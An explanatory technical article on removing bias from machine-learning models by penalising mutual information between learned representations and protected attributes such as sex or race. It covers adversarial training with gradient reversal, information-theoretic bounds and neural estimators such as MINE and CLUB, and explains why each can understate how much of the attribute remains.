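# Removing bias by penalising mutual information between learned representations and protected attributes, and how it fails

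## What is the penalty meant to do?

Banks and employers use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Developers train these models on records of past cases, and if those cases involved discrimination, the models tend to reproduce it. Fair representation learning is a family of methods that try to prevent this by changing how a model represents people internally. The developer picks a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the decision should not depend, and adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows with how much information about the attribute remains in the model's representation of a person. If none remains, decisions based only on that representation cannot vary systematically with the attribute, either directly or through a stand-in for it.

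### Why deleting the column is not enough

Suppose a company wants software to shortlist job applicants, a common but contested use. A plaintiff in California accuses Workday's screening software of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him, as Hale reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026). The company has files on past applicants, each containing an input X (the résumé, education, address and so on), the protected attribute A (here, sex) and the target Y that the model should learn to predict (here, whether the applicant got a callback). Deleting A to remove bias is usually called fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach ineffective because the remaining features redundantly encode A. A feature that correlates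 with A in this way is called a proxy.

Classifiers can still predict gender from résumés after the obvious clues are deleted. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) started from 709,000 résumés sent to eight US technology firms. They paired men with women of similar experience, education and skills, so that occupation alone would not reveal gender, and trained classifiers to predict gender from the text. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.85 on the full text and 0.75 after names, email addresses, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies were removed. A stronger language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped text. Deleting thousands more gender-predictive words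 pushed the AUC towards 0.5, but below about 0.7 the screening model began to get worse. Even those lower AUCs probably understate how much gender information remained, because Parasurama and Sedoc used the old gender classifier and did not train a new one on the résumés with those extra words removed.

Words that seem neutral can also reveal a protected attribute. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each combined with 40 different names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A classifier using word frequencies still separated "male" from "female" résumés, with an AUC of 0.90 for ChatGPT, 0.915 for Gemini and 0.754 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a formally neutral word for a specialist, which appeared more often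 in the women's résumés. The same procedure separated résumés written for German and Turkish names barely better than chance. Leininger and colleagues caution that recoverable gender is a precondition for biased screening, not proof of it.

Tabular data has the same problem as text. Ceccon and colleagues measured it in two datasets widely used in this literature. In Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the other columns predict gender with an AUC of 0.93. In COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, they predict race with an AUC of 0.69. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, adopts an existing distinction between simple proxies, which are single features linked to the attribute, and complex proxies, which are sets of features that reveal it only together. Checking columns one by one doesn't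 help much because it can miss the complex proxies entirely.

### Measuring what a representation carries

Fair representation learning therefore works on all the features at once. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns X into a vector of numbers Z, the representation. A second function, the head, computes the prediction Ŷ from Z. The developer wants Z to keep whatever helps predict Y and lose whatever would reveal A. To remove what reveals A, the developer needs a measure of how much Z reveals about it.

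Information theory supplies one. The entropy of A is the uncertainty about A before one knows anything else, in bits:

H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), summed over the values a of A.

For a yes-or-no variable with probability p of "yes", this becomes h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The conditional entropy H(A|Z) is the uncertainty about A that is left, on average, for someone who knows Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

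I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z).

The mutual information between the representation Z and the protected attribute A is zero exactly when the two are independent, meaning that Z has the same distribution in every group. This condition is called marginal invariance. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* that no predictor of A from Z can then beat chance.

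Suppose half the applicants are men and half are women, so that H(A) = 1 bit, and suppose an encoder keeps only one binary postcode feature, which matches A 80% of the time. Knowing this feature reduces the uncertainty about A to H(A|Z) = h(0.8) = 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.72 ≈ 0.28 bits.

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when a feature reveals some people's group with certainty. Suppose a feature equals 1 for 2% of the women and for nobody else. In the same evenly split population, it carries only about 0.01 bits about A, yet anyone with a value of 1 must be a woman. Sharma, who works on lending, therefore tests a feature by its single most revealing region of values instead of its mutual information with the group.

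With the measure in place, the training objective is short:

minimise (prediction loss) + λ · I(Z;A).

The prediction loss penalises errors in predicting Y, and the weight λ sets how much reducing dependence on A matters relative to accuracy. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. At a very large λ the encoder can do well by mapping every applicant to the same vector, which removes all information about suitability along with all information about A. The useful settings lie in between, and they sacrifice some accuracy whenever A and Y correlate. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* describes full independence as the strongest requirement one can place on a representation, and for this reason warns of large drops in predictive performance.

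Song and colleagues instead state the problem as a constraint, keeping as much information about X as possible while I(Z;A) stays below a ceiling ε. They show that several earlier methods approximate the weighted version of this problem, with the weights fixed in advance. The ceiling limits leakage in bits, whereas λ only sets the weight on leakage, so a developer has to train at several values of λ to learn how much leakage each one allows. In either form, a developer can't read I(Z;A) off a neural network, because it depends on the whole distribution of Z. Developers usually either estimate it directly or use an adversary, a second classifier that learns to predict A from Z while the encoder learns to defeat it.

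Why put the penalty on Z, when it is the decisions that affect people? The answer is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem: no processing of Z can increase the information it carries about A. The proof takes two lines. The information that Z and Ŷ jointly carry about A splits up in two ways,

I(Z;A) + I(Ŷ;A|Z) = I(Ŷ;A) + I(Z;A|Ŷ).

The head computes Ŷ from Z alone, so Ŷ adds no information about A once Z is known, and the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(Z;A). In the postcode example, no head can produce decisions that carry more than 0.28 bits of information about sex. This limit applies even to heads that have not been trained yet and heads that add random noise, but not to a head with a second source of data. If an employer joins Z to a customer file that contains postcodes, the inequality no longer applies, and the employer may well restore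 the information the encoder removed.

### What counts as a fair decision

Independence is a property of Z and A. Fairness, as regulators and applicants understand it, is a property of decisions, and researchers have several competing definitions of it. Three matter most here:

- Demographic parity: every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, so P(Ŷ=1|A=0) = P(Ŷ=1|A=1).
- Equalized odds: every group has the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, so P(Ŷ=1|A=0,Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1|A=1,Y=y) for both y=0 and y=1.
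- Calibration by group: among people with the same score, the same share turn out positive in every group, so P(Y=1|score=s,A=0) = P(Y=1|score=s,A=1). A stricter version also requires that share to equal s.

A University of Toronto (2019) lecture on the subject writes all three as statements of independence and notes that many such definitions are incompatible. For example, if 60% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants would succeed in the job, a model that predicts success perfectly satisfies equalized odds and calibration. But it violates demographic parity, because the share of men it predicts will succeed is 20 percentage points higher than the share of women.

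The penalty I(Z;A) on the mutual information between the representation Z and the protected attribute A is meant to produce demographic parity. If it reaches zero, then by the data processing inequality I(Ŷ;A) is also zero for the prediction Ŷ, so every group gets positive predictions at the same rate. A developer who wants equalized odds has to penalise I(Z;A|Y) instead. That penalty is meant to produce class-conditional invariance, where Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome Y. Neither penalty is meant to produce calibration.

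In practice the penalty rarely reaches exactly zero, so it is worth knowing how much unfairness a given number of bits permits. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, proved a bound for the case of two groups. For any yes-or-no decision computed from Z, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is at most

1 − h⁻¹(H(A|Z)) / max(P(A=0), P(A=1)),

where h⁻¹ is the inverse of h on the range from 0 to ½. For the postcode, h⁻¹(0.72) = 0.2 and the bound is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. An employer who interviews everyone from one postcode area and nobody from the other produces exactly this gap, 80% against 20%. The less comfortable part is what happens near zero. A feature that matches A only 56% of the time carries about 0.01 bits, which looks like nothing, and an employer who follows it still accepts one group 12 points more often than the other. The permitted gap shrinks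 roughly with the square root of the information, so a leakage of a hundredth of a bit is not yet a clean bill of health.

### Two reasons to remove the attribute

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people have when they use these methods. The first is fair allocation, where a single organisation has a single task, such as choosing whom to interview, and wants its model's decisions to be fairer. The second is an invariant representation, where a trusted party with access to both X and A computes Z once and gives it to others, who may train any model they like on it but never receive A.

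The method goes back to *Learning Fair Representations*, in which Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagined an impartial party that builds the representation and a vendor that builds classifiers on top of it. Other researchers had already penalised the mutual information between a model's predictions and the protected attribute; Zemel and colleagues moved the penalty to the representation. Their encoder assigns each person probabilistically to a small set of prototypes, which are learned points in the input space. The objective has three terms: the difference between the groups' average assignment to each prototype, the error in reconstructing X, and the error in predicting Y. On the Adult dataset, the largest difference between groups on any prototype was 0.0027. They also reused the representation to predict age, a task it had not been built for. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with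 a predictor trained on the raw data, and the gap between men and women in positive predictions was more than 97% smaller.

McNamara and colleagues later added a regulator to the scheme. In their example, a credit bureau prepares the data, a bank uses it to decide on loans, and a government authority oversees both. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, also consider third parties whose objectives are unknown when the encoder is trained. This resembles a privacy problem, and Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, treat privacy and fairness with nearly the same mathematics. In their account, the later task is known in the fairness problem but left open in the privacy problem.

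The second purpose is much more demanding. Fair allocation requires only that the one head in use does not rely on any trace of A left in Z, and an auditor can check this by counting decisions. Cerrato and colleagues doubt that a learned representation is even the best tool for fair allocation, since simpler and better-understood methods exist, and they regard the invariant representation as the main selling point. But a representation released to strangers has to withstand every classifier that any of them might train. The parity term of Zemel and colleagues equalises only the average assignments, which guarantees equal treatment by a linear head but not by a more flexible one. They also tested how well A could be predicted from Z, and acknowledged that the result was specific to their method of prediction. McNamara and colleagues argue that a data user who cares only about accuracy has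 an incentive to run such a test with a weak classifier, because that makes the representation look fair.

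## How does an adversary remove a protected attribute?

In adversarial training, a developer trains the encoder, the head and the adversary together. The adversary learns to predict the protected attribute A from the representation Z, while the encoder learns to make those predictions worse and keep the head's predictions of Y good. If a competent adversary can't predict A better than chance, Z carries little information about A. Most of the method's problems come from overestimating how well the adversary can detect that information.

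### One training step

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each small batch of people, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards from the network's output to its input.

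Write θ for the encoder's parameters, ψ for the head's and φ for the adversary's. L_Y is the head's loss and L_A the adversary's. Both are usually cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The objective is

min over θ and ψ, max over φ, of L_Y(θ,ψ) − λ · L_A(θ,φ).

Because L_A has a minus sign, maximising over φ makes the adversary accurate and minimising over θ makes it inaccurate. The solution to this minimax problem is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing only its own parameters.

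The encoder and the adversary need to move L_A in opposite directions, but standard software lowers a single loss for all parameters at once. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. It has no parameters of its own. In the forward direction it passes Z on unchanged, and in the backward direction it multiplies the gradient by −λ. One training step then looks like this:

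```
for each batch of (x, a, y):
    z      = encoder(x)
    loss_Y = cross_entropy(head(z), y)
    loss_A = cross_entropy(adversary(reverse(z)), a)
    backpropagate(loss_Y + loss_A)
    take one descent step for encoder, head and adversary

reverse(z):  forward pass:  return z
             backward pass: multiply the gradient by −λ
```

Suppose Z is a single number z, and the adversary estimates the probability that an applicant is a woman as q = 1/(1 + e^(−wz)), with w = 2. For a woman with z = 0.5, q = 0.73. The gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to z is (q − 1)·w = −0.54, so ordinary training would raise z and make her sex easier to predict. With λ = 1, the encoder receives +0.54 instead, which pushes z down. The encoder also receives the head's gradient, and λ sets how much weight the adversary's gradient has when the two conflict.

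Instead of using gradient reversal, some developers alternate between updating the adversary with the encoder frozen and updating the encoder with the adversary frozen. Xie, Dai and colleagues note in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017) that alternating gives more control over the balance between the two, but they chose gradient reversal because earlier researchers had found it easier to optimise.

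### From the adversary's loss to mutual information

The adversary's loss gives an estimate of I(Z;A), the quantity that the developer wants to penalise. Let p(a|z) be the true probability of each group given Z, and q(a|z) the adversary's estimate. The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

L_A = E[−log q(a|z)] = H(A|Z) + E[KL(p‖q)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Since H(A|Z) = H(A) − I(Z;A), rearranging gives

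I(Z;A) = H(A) − L_A + E[KL(p‖q)] ≥ H(A) + E[log q(a|z)].

Equality holds only when the adversary's estimate matches the true conditional distribution. H(A) depends only on the sizes of the groups, so an encoder that raises L_A lowers the right-hand side. But the right-hand side is only a lower bound on the mutual information, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the mutual information falls. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) derives the adversarial loss in this way and suggests that training the adversary for longer may help, because it brings the bound closer to the true value.

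The postcode feature that matches A 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits about A. For this same representation, the adversary's lower bound on the mutual information varies with the probability it assigns to the matching value of A. If it has learned to assign 80%, the bound equals the true 0.28 bits. If it is only partly trained and assigns 60%, the bound is 0.15 bits. If it is overconfident and assigns 99%, the bound is −0.34 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so that last figure shows only that the adversary is badly calibrated.

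Xie and colleagues worked out what happens if the adversary is perfect. For any fixed encoder, the best possible adversary outputs the true p(a|z), and the encoder's problem becomes

minimise H(Y|Z) − λ · H(A|Z).

This objective matches the developer's goal of certainty about Y and uncertainty about A. When A and Y are unrelated, the encoder can achieve both in full; otherwise, λ sets the trade-off between them. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and reach the optimum, which a developer cannot directly check after training. Later guarantees make similar assumptions. For example, *FairITR* (2026), which applies the method to rules for choosing a patient's treatment, proves that treatment decisions are independent of the protected attribute at the global optimum of the game.

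A developer can check how close L_A is to H(A), the loss of an adversary that knows only the group sizes. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' next answers, made this comparison for several values of λ. At λ = 1, the adversary's final loss was within 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) of H(A). With two equal groups, even a leak this small permits a gap of about 10 percentage points in acceptance rates. The true leak may also be larger, since the adversary gives only a lower bound.

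A loss near chance can also mean that the adversary never learned anything. The audit tested for this by lowering λ to 0.1, which lets more group information through. On one model, the adversary's loss then fell to 0.666 nats, below the chance level of 0.692, so it was capable of learning. On another model, AKT, the adversary did not learn even then, so a loss near chance is poor evidence of removal for that model.

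### How the designs developed

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trace the idea of learning a representation against a predictor to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. The idea became popular after 2014 with generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier that learns to detect generated images.

Ganin and Lempitsky used an adversary for domain adaptation rather than fairness. In domain adaptation, a model learns from labelled images of one kind and has to work on unlabelled images of another. Their adversary predicted which of the two sets an image came from. For a classifier trained on ordinary digits and tested on digits blended with patches of colour photographs, adding the adversary raised accuracy from 57% to 81%. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) adds that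 the theory holds only if the adversary can compute every function that the head can. An adversary simpler than the head may miss information that the head uses.

Edwards and Storkey replaced the domain with a protected attribute. Their objective has three weighted terms, for reconstructing X, predicting Y and defeating the adversary, and they updated the networks in strict alternation. They compared their method with the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, which equalises only average assignments to prototypes, whereas the adversary can respond to any difference between the groups that it can learn. They trained each method with 100 random settings on each of five splits of the data and scored it by accuracy minus a multiple of the gap in positive predictions. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the attribute, the adversarial method scored higher at every multiple they tried, and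 significantly higher at most of them. It also scored higher across most of the range on hospital data, where the task was to predict readmission and the attribute was race. These results were encouraging for 2015, but they measured the decisions of a single logistic regression head, so they are much weaker evidence about the representation than about those decisions.

Xie and colleagues extended the method to attributes with many values. Earlier penalties compared groups two at a time, so the number of comparisons grew with the square of the number of groups, but one adversary can handle all the groups. On the Adult dataset, with age as the protected attribute, they reported 84.4% accuracy, against 82.3% for Zemel and colleagues' method. A logistic regression predicted age from their representation about as accurately as always guessing the largest group.

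They also gave the encoder A as an input, reasoning that an encoder can correct for something only if it has information about it. For example, it can brighten a dark photograph if its input indicates that the photograph is dark. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives a small example with synthetic data. The model received a protected attribute r, equal to 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u that was on average one unit higher in the group with r = 1. Ordinary training gave a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r. Training with an adversary gave roughly 0.6u − 0.6r plus a constant. Deleting r from the inputs would have left the group difference in u, but the negative weight on r cancels it, because u − r has the same distribution in both groups.

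Madras and colleagues changed the adversary's loss. Cross-entropy counts every person equally, so when one group is much larger, that group dominates the loss. Their adversary h outputs a guess of 0 or 1 for A, and its score averages within each group first:

score(h) = P(h(Z)=0 | A=0) + P(h(Z)=1 | A=1) − 1.

The best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the gap between the groups' acceptance rates for any head g that makes yes-or-no decisions from Z. The head's decisions, or their opposites, can serve as guesses about A. The score of those guesses equals the gap, and the best possible adversary scores at least as high. Here too the guarantee needs the best possible adversary, because a weaker one will understate the limit. On Adult, each version of the objective tended to give the best trade-off for the fairness measure it targeted, at least where the gaps were small. Elsewhere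 the results were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

Zhang and colleagues moved the adversary to the end of the model, where it sees the prediction Ŷ instead of Z. More precisely, it sees the model's continuous output, because a gradient cannot pass through a hard yes-or-no decision. They also changed the update, so that the predictor follows

∇L_Y − proj(∇L_Y onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A,

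where α plays the role of λ. The middle term removes the part of the prediction gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Without it, a step that improves the prediction can end up helping the adversary.

An adversary that receives only Ŷ penalises I(Ŷ;A), which can be far smaller than I(Z;A). This is enough for an organisation that wants one model's decisions to satisfy demographic parity, but it gives no reason to think that A has been removed from Z. Madras and colleagues point out that, with an optimal adversary and their loss, giving the adversary only the outputs amounts to adding the demographic parity gap to the training loss, which a developer can do without an adversary. They applied theirs to Z because they wanted to release the representation to others, and in their experiments the representation also transferred more fairly to new tasks.

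Gradient reversal is still in regular use. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes it as the foundational adversarial strategy in speech recognition and related fields. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies essentially the 2014 design to hiring scores, with a shared encoder, a head that predicts the score and an adversary that predicts gender.

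### Giving the adversary the outcome

An adversary that sees only Z or Ŷ targets marginal invariance, and so demographic parity. A developer who wants equalized odds gives the adversary the true outcome Y as well. The same derivation then yields

I(Z;A|Y) ≥ H(A|Y) + E[log q(a|z,y)].

The chance level is now H(A|Y), the uncertainty about A that remains once Y is known. The adversary will learn whatever relation exists between outcome and group, and the encoder can only ensure that Z adds no further information about A. If the encoder succeeds against the best possible adversary, the result is class-conditional invariance.

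In the applicant pool with equal numbers of men and women, 60% of the men and 40% of the women would succeed in the job. If Z equals Y, someone who sees from Z that an applicant would succeed can guess "man" and be right 60% of the time, so I(Z;A) is 1 − h(0.6) ≈ 0.03 bits. An ordinary adversary penalises this perfect predictor, but a conditional adversary doesn't, because it is given Y as well as Z, and I(Z;A|Y) is zero. It needs Y only during training, so the finished model can still score applicants whose outcomes are unknown. For equal opportunity, which equalises error rates for only one outcome, Zhang and colleagues suggest training the adversary only on people with that outcome.

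They tested the equalized odds version on Adult, again with sex as the attribute:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False-negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences between women and men were not statistically significant. So the method worked as intended on one dataset, with a logistic regression as the predictor. But the false-negative rates became equal almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men, and it barely improved at finding high-earning women.

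### Why training goes wrong

The minimax objective requires the maximum over φ, meaning a fully trained adversary for each state of the encoder. That would take far too long, so in practice the adversary takes about one step per batch, starting from its previous parameters. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes gradient reversal as carrying out the inner maximisation "implicitly", but these updates only approximate it. If the encoder changes faster than the adversary can adapt, L_A rises because the adversary is out of date, and the developer sees the same value as if the encoder had removed the attribute.

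Edwards and Storkey also observed that a very competent adversary gives the encoder weak gradients, while an incompetent one gives it uninformative gradients. The gradient in the training step is (q − 1)·w, which nearly vanishes when the adversary is almost certain and right, because q is then close to 1. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy passed, say, 90%, and the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, and found that this sometimes helped. The mutual information bound requires the strongest possible adversary, but the encoder learns best from one that still makes mistakes. I don't see this conflict resolved in the early designs.

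Training may never converge, even when the encoder and adversary are evenly matched. In the simplest game of this kind, one player picks x to minimise the product xy and the other picks y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players take small simultaneous gradient steps, they circle that point and slowly drift away from it. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, found similar circling in a simplified adversarial model with one weight each for the encoder, the head and the adversary. *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) concludes that, in domain adaptation, standard optimisers can break the conditions for convergence unless the developer tunes them carefully and keeps the learning rate small. It proposes replacing them with more accurate numerical solvers.

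Sometimes the encoder reduces its adversary to chance accuracy by scrambling the attribute instead of removing it. Let u be an unrelated yes-or-no feature, such as whether an applicant was born on an even day of the month. Suppose the encoder outputs u and a second bit v, which equals u for men and the opposite of u for women. Neither bit alone carries any information about sex, and a logistic regression adversary given both cannot beat chance. But comparing the two bits reveals the applicant's sex with certainty. I(Z;A) is therefore a full bit, while this adversary's lower bound on it is zero. More capable adversaries can detect this particular encoding, and capacity also matters in practice. In their translation experiments, Xie and colleagues found that a simpler feedforward adversary did not work where a recurrent network did.

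Roy and Boddeti identified another form of the problem, caused by the loss itself. The encoder is trained to raise the adversary's loss, which is higher for a confident wrong answer than for an uncertain one. If the encoder swaps the codes for men and women, the adversary's loss rises sharply, although Z reveals sex as clearly as before. Once the adversary has relearned the code, the encoder can swap it back. Roy and Boddeti instead train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output, which is highest when every class is given equal probability. On synthetic data, a fresh classifier then recovered the attribute 63% of the time, compared with 70% for the usual loss. On Adult the figures were 65.5% and 67.7%, but about two thirds of the people in that dataset are men, so neither is clearly better than always guessing "man". *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based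 Adversarial Training* (2025) extends the entropy approach by splitting the representation into a part for the target and a part for everything else.

If the adversary used in training can't predict a protected attribute, that is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new classifiers recovered gender from data on which the original adversaries had almost entirely failed, and relates what an adversary misses to the divergence term in the bound. Tracking an upper bound on the mutual information as well is a partial safeguard. Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) did this at Spotify in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, where they used gradient reversal to make a ranking model's representation of each item less informative about the user. The upper bound after training was at most a fifth of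 the lower bound for the original model. If both bounds are valid, the information fell by a factor of at least five, but the upper bound is guaranteed only if the critic, the network that estimates it, is optimal.

This makes the method sensitive to λ and to the learning rates. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because an untrained adversary gives the encoder mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues wanted equalized odds, but their early models were often closer to demographic parity. They improved results by increasing α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the predictor's step size, but still called the method "often touchy" because wrong settings made training diverge quickly. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the adversary a learning rate five times the encoder's, while *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) uses one optimiser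 for both, holds λ constant within each run and tries six values between 0 and 0.5. A value of λ from one project is a poor guide for another, because its effect depends on the scale of both losses and on the adversary's design.

Felekis and colleagues recommend raising λ from zero and keeping the largest value at which performance on validation data stays within a chosen tolerance of the unpenalised model's. This protects accuracy but does not ensure that enough of the attribute is removed. Where A and Y are strongly related, performance may fall to the lowest level the tolerance allows while much of A is still in Z. Felekis and colleagues therefore also check the information estimates.

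## How is mutual information estimated and penalised directly?

An adversary's loss gives one estimate of I(Z;A), the mutual information between the representation Z and the protected attribute A. Developers can instead use a dedicated estimator and add its output to the training objective as the penalty. Every estimator has some error, and when the goal is to remove an attribute, the direction of the error matters more than its size. If the estimate is too low, a developer will conclude that the attribute has been removed when it hasn't.

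### Why the quantity is hard to compute

Mutual information compares the real joint distribution of Z and A with the one they would have if they were independent. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

I(Z;A) = E[log( p(z,a) / (p(z)·p(a)) )].

For the postcode feature that matches A 80% of the time, there are only four combinations of postcode and sex, so a developer can compute the mutual information by counting how often each occurs and adding up four terms. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues point out in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2018) that exact computation is feasible only for discrete variables like these, or where the distributions are known.

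An encoder usually outputs dozens or hundreds of real numbers, and the developer has a sample of these vectors but no formula for their density. Splitting each number into "high" and "low" would let the developer estimate mutual information by counting the vectors in each cell, but a vector of 128 numbers would have 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3 × 10³⁸, and almost all of them would be empty. Older methods avoid the grid, for example by using distances between nearest neighbours. Belghazi and colleagues compared one of these methods with their own neural estimator on Gaussian data. Both were almost exactly right when each of the two variables was a single number, but the neural estimator was much more accurate when each had 20 dimensions. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) adds that the older methods' gradients are difficult to calculate, and without a gradient the encoder can't learn from the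 penalty.

### Lower bounds

Belghazi and colleagues' mutual information neural estimator, or MINE, trains a critic T, a network that takes a pair (z,a) and outputs one number. It relies on the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which holds for any T whose averages are finite:

I(Z;A) ≥ E_joint[T(z,a)] − log E_indep[exp T(z,a)].

E_joint averages over real people. For E_indep, the program shuffles the attributes within the batch, which pairs each representation with a random person's attribute. Gradient ascent on the right-hand side trains the critic to score real pairs high and shuffled pairs low.

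The best possible critic outputs the logarithm of p(z,a)/(p(z)·p(a)). In the postcode example, matching pairs make up 80% of the real pairs and 50% of the shuffled ones, so they score ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. Mismatched pairs score ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The average over real pairs is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19, and the bound's logarithmic term is zero. The bound is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, which equals the true mutual information, and a worse critic would give a lower figure.

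This guarantee holds for exact averages, but a developer has only a sample. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes MINE as a provable lower bound only in the limit of large samples. On a small sample, a flexible critic can memorise which pairs are real, and the estimate may then exceed the true mutual information. During training, taking the logarithm of an average over a small batch biases the gradient, and Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average. The same term also causes high variance, according to *A Perspective on Neural Capacity Estimation* (2022), and *CCMI* (2019) found the estimates very sensitive to network size, batch size and learning rate. According to *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025), current theory doesn't explain whether MINE,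 as trained in practice, finds good approximations.

Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, used MINE as the penalty. Their training loop looks like this:

```
repeat:
    K times, with the encoder frozen:
        z = encoder(x);  a' = shuffle(a)
        estimate = mean(T(z,a)) − log(mean(exp(T(z,a'))))
        take one step on T to raise the estimate
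    once, with T frozen:
        take one step on encoder and head to lower
        prediction loss + λ · estimate
```

They set K to 80 for digit images and 40 for face photographs. MINE was more stable with short representations, so they added a layer of only 128 units to the face model. MINE also needed large batches, and they clipped the penalty's gradient to keep it from overwhelming the prediction loss. In the hardest version of the digit task, where colour revealed the digit during training, the penalty raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 48% to 86%.

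Ragonesi and colleagues present this as an alternative to adversarial training. They argue that a fully trained adversary leaves the encoder with almost no gradient, whereas MINE can converge before every encoder step because mutual information is unbounded. This argument is weak for protected attributes. The critic still maximises a quantity that the encoder minimises, so this is still a minimax problem. I(Z;A) also can't exceed H(A), which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no attribute. If Z separates men from women completely, the mutual information is at its maximum and small changes to Z don't reduce it, so even a perfect estimator gives the encoder no useful gradient.

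MINE also shares a more basic problem with the adversary's loss. The encoder can lower the bound by widening its gap from the true value instead of removing information. For example, if the encoder splits sex across two bits that must be compared to recover it, a critic that can't compare them gives an estimate of zero. Retraining the critic helps only if it can find the new encoding. Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) reject MINE as a fairness penalty for this reason in *FairEnc*, a method for training medical image models. Lower bounds work well when a developer wants to increase mutual information, because raising the bound guarantees that the true value is at least that high.

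Ragonesi and colleagues also use the estimate to choose λ. They take the largest value at which the model still fits the training data and the estimate falls. They therefore don't need unbiased validation data, but this rule equally favours settings where the attribute has been removed from the representation and settings where MINE underestimates the mutual information.

Some penalties don't try to measure information in bits at all. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, start from a lower bound related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

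E_joint[−sp(−T)] − E_indep[sp(T)], where sp(t) = log(1 + eᵗ).

When Z and A are independent, the best critic outputs zero everywhere and this expression equals −2 ln 2, about −1.39. It scores dependence rather than measuring an amount of information. Zhu and colleagues replace the attribute label with features extracted by a second branch of the network, and they pair features from different images with a similar bias. They aim to remove pink and rose along with "red". Their final estimator lies below the Jensen–Shannon expression, so the encoder has even more room to lower the score without removing the information.

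### Upper bounds

Pushing an upper bound towards zero would force the true value down with it. Cheng and colleagues' contrastive log-ratio upper bound, or CLUB, is

I_CLUB = E_joint[log p(a|z)] − E_indep[log p(a|z)].

CLUB measures how much more probable Z makes a person's own attribute than a randomly chosen person's. It exceeds I(Z;A) by the KL divergence from the independent distribution to the joint one. This excess is never negative, and it is zero only when Z and A are independent. For the postcode, CLUB is 0.60 bits, while I(Z;A) is 0.28 bits.

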